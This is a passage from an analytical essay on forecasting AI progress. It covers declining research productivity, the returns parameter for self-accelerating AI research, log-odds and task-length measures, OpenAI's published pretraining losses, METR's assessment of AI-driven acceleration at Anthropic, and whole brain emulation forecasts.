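| Chips, 1971–2014 | Fell 8-fold | Fell 26-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | Fell 52-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | Fell 3.8-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
| Cancer survival, 1975–2006 | Fell 4.8-fold | Fell 1.2-fold |
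| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | Fell 25-fold | Fell 5.3-fold |

For crops, the narrow count covers research on seeds, and the broader one adds research on pesticides and other crop protection. For medicine, the narrow count covers clinical trials, and the broader one covers all scientific publications on the disease. Cotton research became either much less productive or more productive, depending on whether pesticide research is included. Most of the other results show a decline, so the general finding is fairly convincing, but a forecaster should not rely on any single rate.

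The choice of output matters even more. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas, and they admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold when measured by percentage growth. But the number of transistors that each researcher added per year rose about 165,000-fold, because the number on a chip grew about three-million-fold. For medicine, they count years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade.

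Another measure is the number of patents per unit of research input. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes a study of 45 years of patenting by American firms, which found that this number was rising. The study also found a fairly steady relationship between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in productivity. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a change in the law can alter how many inventions firms patent without changing how much they invent.

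Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. Chips improved at a steady rate for more than forty years despite such a fall, because companies kept hiring more researchers. A long-range forecast therefore depends largely on whether the number of researchers can keep growing, and AI might supply the extra ones.

### The returns parameter and AI researchers

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to measure how research effort turns into progress. They use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

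growth rate of *A* = θ·*A*^(−β)·*I*^λ

*A* is the efficiency that the research improves, such as how much a program achieves with a given amount of compute. *I* is the research input at a given time, and θ is a constant. A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as efficiency rises. λ shows how much having more people work at the same time helps, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The returns parameter is *r* = λ/β.

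The meaning of *r* is simplest when λ is 1. *A*^β is then proportional to cumulative research effort, ignoring the starting level. Doubling that effort doubles *A*^β, which multiplies *A* by 2^(1/β), or 2^*r*. So *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies an *r* of about 0.32, so one doubling of productivity takes about three doublings of cumulative effort.

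If AI does the research, *r* = 1 is the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. Suppose AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.25, for example, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.8 instead, each takes 19 percent longer, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

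The threshold is higher than 1 if research also depends on something that better software cannot increase, such as computers for experiments. If AI labour and a fixed supply of experimental hardware contribute equally, so that *I* is the square root of their product, *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The threshold is lower than 1 if the gains also pay for more hardware.

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for four kinds of software.

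| Domain | Median estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All the medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Each estimate relies on a single average rate of progress and measures input by counting the people who published papers on the subject. The result for SAT solvers assumes that the algorithms doubled in efficiency every two years, but Grace found that solvers in competitions between 2007 and 2011 improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. With those rates and the same growth in the number of authors, the quick estimate of *r* (output growth divided by input growth) falls from 4.2 to between 0.6 and 1.7. This is only a rough check because the periods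 differ, but it suggests that even the clearest result in the table could be above or below 1.

Longer records don't always help. Bloom and colleagues' figures for American productivity cover 67 years, but research input and productivity rose together so closely that Erdil and colleagues could not estimate λ and β separately. For separating the two, the 67 years contained about as much information as three independent observations. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the measured research input had no effect on productivity.

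### Scores that approach a ceiling

A benchmark score cannot rise above 100 percent, so gains measured in percentage points have to shrink eventually, even if the model is improving as fast as ever. Log-odds correct for this. If a model gets a share *p* of the questions right, its log-odds are:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Going from 2 to 4 percent raises the log-odds by 0.71, and going from 10 to 20 percent raises them by 0.81, so the two steps are nearly the same size on this scale. A rise from 10 to 12 percent is only about a quarter as large. The scale is symmetric around 50 percent, so a rise from 96 to 98 percent is also a step of 0.71.

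Todd forecast that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and by September 2026 it had already reached 94 percent. Going from 94 to 97 percent would double the odds of a correct answer from about 16 to 1 to 32 to 1, which is as large a step in odds as going from 2 to 4 percent. His forecast was still much too slow, though by somewhat less than it appears from the raw scores.

Grace's practical reason for the correction is that one more percentage point of accuracy probably makes translation software more useful at 90 percent than at 30 percent. The extra point removes a tenth of the errors at 90 percent but only one in seventy at 30 percent.

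The correction fails if the true ceiling is below 100 percent. Suppose 5 percent of a test's answer key is wrong, so that a perfect model would score 95. A rise from 90 to 94 counts as a step of 1.65 if the formula uses the true ceiling, but only 0.55 if it uses 100, so a model that had nearly mastered the test would seem to have stalled. Small samples also make the measure unreliable. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is only two more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

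### Tasks made of many steps

Even small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the length of task that a model completes with success rate *s*:

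*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9 percent, that length rises to about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, because it removes nine-tenths of the errors.

Steadily shrinking gains in per-step accuracy can therefore produce exponential growth in task length. Going from one step to two requires raising accuracy from 50 to 71 percent, while going from 32 steps to 64 requires raising it only from 97.9 to 98.9 percent. The later gains can still take far more compute, because each doubling of task length requires cutting the error rate per step roughly in half. If errors fell as slowly as reducible loss does when α is 0.05, every doubling would take about a million times as much compute.

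To test how well models carry out long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, which answered without reasoning first, was still right in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

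Accuracy fell as the task went on, so the assumption that steps are independent was wrong. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. Larger models completed longer tasks, but size alone did not eliminate this effect. Models that reasoned before answering did not become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

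The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, when a model may notice and fix its mistakes. It shows how small gains can have large effects, but it can't replace measuring how well models do on long tasks.

### Chess by all four methods

Chess has enough data to compare the methods. In the table, two programs start out equally strong, and one then gets more computing power. Each tenfold increase adds 242 Elo points, the average from Thompson and colleagues. The expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the lead in Elo points. The last column uses that score as the chance of winning each game, so it overstates the length of winning runs if there are many draws.

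| Compute | Elo lead | Expected score | Log-odds | Winning run achieved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 game |
| 10× | 242 | 80% | 1.4 | 3 games |
| 100× | 484 | 94% | 2.8 | 12 games |
| 1,000× | 726 | 98.5% | 4.2 | 46 games |
| 10,000× | 968 | 99.6% | 5.6 | 183 games |

Returns diminish steeply when measured against compute, since each further gain of 242 points requires ten times as much compute as the last. This is the relevant result for anyone budgeting for hardware or predicting what happens if computing stops getting cheaper.

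Each tenfold increase raises the log-odds by the same 1.4, but the last one adds only about one percentage point to the expected score. The score flattens only because the opponent has become too weak to measure further improvement. The log-odds are therefore a better way to tell whether a program is still improving when its score levels off.

The winning run grows about fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute, so each increase adds more games than the one before. The length of the run is the relevant measure when a single failure spoils the whole job. It is less useful for judging the value of one game, where the difference between a 98.5 and a 99.6 percent chance of winning hardly matters.

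Erdil and colleagues studied about a decade of work on Stockfish, a free chess program. The number of tests its developers ran each day grew 23 percent a year, while the program's efficiency grew an average of 55 percent a year. If efficiency had grown at a steady rate, research productivity, meaning the percentage gain per test, would have fallen by about a fifth each year. But progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. The same amount of testing will probably produce smaller percentage gains over time.

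Whether AI developers could make Stockfish improve faster and faster depends on whether *r* is above 1, and two estimates from the same data disagree. Dividing the growth rates gives 0.55 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 2.4. Fitting the full law gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below 1 but not by a statistically significant margin. The full fit is more trustworthy because dividing the growth rates works only under conditions that Stockfish did not meet, such as steady exponential growth in both input and output.

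Even the full fit depends on how Elo points are converted into efficiency. Erdil and colleagues assumed that doubling a program's speed adds about 99 Elo points, on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor. Thompson and colleagues' historical average implies about 73. Using that figure would raise *r* to about 1.1, because the same gain in Elo would mean a larger gain in efficiency. The forecast would then change from progress that gradually slows to progress that keeps accelerating. The contributor's figure is probably better for Stockfish, since the historical average mixes many older programs.

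## Whether AI progress slowed or sped up after 2024

In the autumn of 2024, several people close to the field thought that bigger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains. Two years later, people mostly argued about how much AI progress had sped up. The pessimists were partly right, since OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years, but its models still became far more capable during that time.

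### The plateau forecasts

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for larger training runs, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference audience that computing power was growing but the supply of text was not, because "we have but one internet". He said pretraining as people knew it would therefore "unquestionably end", but gave no date.

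That June, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers would be using about as much text as the entire public stock of human writing if datasets kept growing at the same rate.

Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", took the Orion story as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in December 2024 that progress would be harder in 2025 because "the low-hanging fruit is gone", though he did not expect it to stop. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility in The New Yorker that AI would not get much better.

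Only Villalobos and colleagues gave a measurable threshold with dates. The others gave neither a threshold nor a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecasts. Readers can still check their claims about pretraining separately from their claims about capability.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Outsiders had little evidence to check the pretraining claim against until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a 37 percent chance. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 (a 40 percent chance) and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (47 percent).

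Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had been code-named Orion. Sutskever was therefore broadly right about the state of pretraining in 2024, at least at OpenAI.

His forecast has done worse. OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take less than one at the later rate.

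The figure of 7.1 is imprecise because it comes from fitting two joined lines, which have four adjustable values, to only about a dozen points. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The measurement itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says one possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change. If the new method splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.01 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden real progress in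 2024, but it could not by itself explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining had merely become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. But Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would be needed to settle whether returns diminished. If OpenAI used vastly more compute in 2026, loss could have fallen faster each month even though each unit of compute reduced it by less.

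A shortage of data has not stopped pretraining either, but Villalobos and colleagues' range of dates runs until 2032, so their estimate may still prove right. However, running out of new text would matter less than Sutskever implied if developers can keep improving the text they already have. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data accounted for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2019 and 2025.

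### Why the loss fell so fast

The break in February probably did not happen mainly because AI had begun to do much of the research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in March its agents could complete without help only 23 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Researchers must also have designed the first of the improved models some months before release, when the agents were weaker still. AI help is a more plausible reason for the continued fall later in the year, since the agents' completion rate on these tasks had reached 46 percent by October.

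Pachocki seems to expect the larger effect later. He wrote that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to those advances.

The rival explanation is a delayed scale-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Under this explanation, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large training run. gw argues that any other explanation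 has to be more convincing than this one, but does not claim that it is definitely what happened.

A rough calculation supports gw. Loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate before the break but only about a quarter of the rate after it, so much of the sevenfold acceleration comes from how flat the curve was before 2026.

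Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Nobody can compare the two companies' loss levels, because each measured loss on its own text. But if the obstacle in 2024 had been a worldwide shortage of data, it should have affected Anthropic too.

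If AI is driving the improvement, loss should keep falling quickly in 2027. If the cause is a delayed scale-up, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the 2026 rate and around three years at the earlier rate.

Even a correct forecast of the loss would not have shown what the models could do. Commenting on the chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

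### How capability rose while loss stayed flat

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example. Their scores on the capabilities index differ by 22 points, although their pretraining losses are about the same. This difference in scores is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

Most of it came from reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, trying approaches and checking them. This can turn a wrong answer into a right one without making the base model any better at prediction. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic brought big gains on the capabilities index but almost no change in loss.

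Forecasts in 2024 that capability would level off because pretraining had leveled off were therefore wrong, even if pretraining did level off. Epoch AI found that scores on the capabilities index rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier models, in addition to a one-off jump. The logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed much the same pattern. Pichai's expectation that progress would be harder in 2025 does not fit these measures, although the work may well have felt harder to researchers.

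In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress is not reflected in lower loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. So about half of their progress came without a reduction in loss. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, but it may not hold for the leading companies' closed models.

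The opposite puzzle appeared in February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the capabilities index nor METR's version of it, the MCI, showed a break. According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on 5 December. They think models also differ in how much they gain from writing extra output tokens before they answer. Both indexes allow long outputs, so using the extra tokens better can raise a model's score even when loss hardly changes.

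If this is right, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by making better use of long answers, and in 2026 more of the improvement came from pretraining. Overall progress could have been steady while its sources changed. METR published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The idea also depends on a second factor that nobody has measured separately, and such a factor could reconcile almost any two curves. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same low limit on output tokens. If the idea is right, scores under that limit should improve faster in 2026, as the loss did.

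### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence about one company's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

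METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, called AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

The table sets these estimates beside the other measures of a change in pace.

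| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, log time horizon and mathematics index | 2024, with reasoning models | About 2–3 |
| WeirdML V2 (unusual machine-learning tasks) | No change found | About 1 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers included | October 2025 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

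METR gives two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the speed-up. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

A third reason follows from nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the boost from reasoning training a year after OpenAI. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so AI agents need not have caused the later speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right, including OpenAI makes the later speed-up look smaller because OpenAI's progress was already fast in the earlier period.

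Combined revenue growth can also speed up when no individual company's growth does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

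### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

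The redactions matter most for judging what caused the speed-up. Outsiders can partly check the speed-up itself, because nostalgebraist also finds it in Epoch AI's public index. They can't check METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it, because, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for believing AI was the main cause are redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation. If progress really sped up to 1.4 times the earlier rate and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to only about 1.3 times that rate.

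Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The new assessment also led several forecasters to move their dates for automated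 AI research earlier.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica's summary limits the finding to obvious bottlenecks over the next year, too short a period to support a ten-year forecast.

The finding does not mean that each unit of research effort buys as much progress as before. Cotra estimates how much extra research labour a doubling of progress would take. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, and only the methods sped up. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, methods now have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total:

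0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour. By her estimate, progress speeds up only because AI supplies so much more labour.

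Anthropic's staff reported informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. This is weak support for her figure, because she calls it very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If labour mattered much less than experiments, the same doubling would need far more than ten times the labour.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model let AI speed up its own development, draws a more limited conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that the assessment rules out the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, since progress doubled while the growth of computing power did not speed up. His argument assumes that AI labour caused most of the doubling. He thinks the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument is that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still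 slow progress later.

Davidson also points out that some methods may bring gains only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggested. If so, AI researchers could run short of improvements unless companies keep building larger computers. He therefore changed his view a lot on how soon AI will automate AI research, and only moderately on whether progress will keep accelerating once it does.

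### Uneven progress across domains

The acceleration since 2024 is clearest in mathematics and programming, the focus of all three measures on which Epoch AI found a speedup. Companies have worked hard on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on such conditions, but Epoch AI could also have missed a change because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

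Progress has been fastest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not merely finding counterexamples.

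The count does not mean that AI became many times better at mathematics in half a year, because if many famous problems are of similar difficulty, steadily improving AI will solve few of them for years and then a large number at once. The pace also can't last, since only 68 problems remained on the list, and at 32 every six months they would run out in about thirteen months. The remaining problems may be harder, so a slowdown in the count during 2027 would be weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

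Agents' performance is less even on research tasks inside AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Their average completion rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, from 23 to 46 percent, a gain of about 1.05 in log-odds in seven months. If they improve at writing this code at that average pace, they will need about 16 months to go from 25 to 79 percent, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds.

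Models lag further behind on tasks that call for judgment. For a November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasting the automation of AI research requires knowing how quickly models are improving at this kind of work, which one set of results can't show.

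Faster work on one task may also have little effect on the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Simple arithmetic can reproduce a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release then falls to:

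0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

Releases rise by 30 percent. If coding then became twice as fast, the total increase would be only about 42 percent, because most of the remaining time goes to work that AI has not sped up.

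## Forecasts that AI will come from copying a brain

Moravec and Cotra used only one figure about the brain, its computing power. Other forecasters expect people to reach human-level AI by copying a brain. This method, called whole brain emulation, involves scanning a brain finely enough to see its structure, reconstructing its neurons and their connections from the images, and running the result as a program that behaves like the original brain.

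Forecasters like the idea of copying a brain because nobody would have to work out how intelligence arises. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that researchers would need to know only the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts affect one another. They thought this gave emulation a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

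An emulation has to work internally as the brain does, not just produce similar output. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was gone.

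### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, from broad functions down to quantum physics. The plan assumes that at some level the finer details stop mattering, just as a program can imitate an old computer without modelling the currents in its circuits. In an informal poll, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, while two suspected that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9.

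The table shows the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at some of these levels, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | If ordinary computers set the trend | If supercomputers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Each neuron's electrical pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
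| 5 | Voltages and currents in small parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also the states of proteins | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Spending $1 billion would make the dates 19 years earlier on the first trend and 11 years earlier on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The years in the table concern only hardware, so their accuracy does not depend on whether anyone ever scans a brain.

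Three of those years have passed, two of them (2019 and 2023) since the roadmap appeared, and hardware has so far landed between the two trends. In 2025, a graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $2,000, so $1 million bought 5 × 10¹⁶. That is a twentieth of what level 4 requires, and on the supercomputer trend $1 million would have bought the full amount by 2019. The trend for ordinary computers was too pessimistic. On that trend, $1 million would have bought only 10¹⁵ in 2023, but ten of these cards do that for $20,000.

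Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues find that for mammal brains the limits are now memory and communication between chips. One modern chip can calculate fast enough to run a model of a mouse brain with simplified neurons, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 0.288 terabytes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, says the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

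### Markram's ten years

The best-known promise with a deadline came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who spoke at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009. Fildes's *Artificial brain '10 years away'* quoted him as saying of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". Markram said that if it worked, he would send a hologram to TED to talk. On the tenth anniversary, Orbiter (2019) reported that he had not succeeded.

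Markram directed the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which began in 2005 with a small piece of rat brain. His short-range forecasts were better. In 2006 he expected to need up to two more years to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons, according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. By 2009, in *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he said that a proof of concept on a small part of the rodent brain was done.

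A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Growing the model from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion takes 23 doublings, so to keep his ten-year promise, the model had to double in size about every five months. The project's last major model, published in 2024, had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion connections. If the 10,000-neuron column dates from 2008, the model doubled about every 22 months.

Besides being too small, the model was built without a wiring diagram of the tissue. The team filled a virtual block of rat cortex with computer-generated neurons, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain that is realistic only statistically. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments, but the team had used some of them to calibrate it. Many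 different settings can also produce the same activity, so a match is weak evidence that the model works as the tissue does.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's larger Human Brain Project for a grant of more than €1 billion over ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Henry Markram*. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission threatening to boycott the project. They thought its scientific approach was too narrow and its management poor, and many critics considered a simulation of the whole human brain premature. A mediator largely agreed with the complaints in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and shifted towards building shared tools. When it ended in 2023 it had produced brain atlases, a computing platform for researchers and brain-inspired computers, but no working copy of a human brain. The critics' doubts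 proved more accurate than Markram's promise, though the critics gave no date or probability that could be scored.

Judged by the number of neurons, Markram's forecast of a simulated human brain came true about five years late. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model that Lu and colleagues published in 2024, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, at least 65 times slower than a real brain. But Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from medical scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres wide, far too coarse to show a neuron. Markram had promised a "detailed, realistic" model, and by that standard his forecast is still unfulfilled.

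### Extrapolating from wiring diagrams

An emulation needs a brain's actual connections, so the growth of complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, is a better measure of progress than the size of simulations. To make a connectome, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice.

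| What researchers mapped | Published | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 |
| Brain of a fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 |
| Brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly | 2025 | about 166,000 |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 |

The mouse sample is only 0.2 percent of the brain, and people had fully checked about 2 percent of the sample's neurons, so it does not count as a complete diagram.

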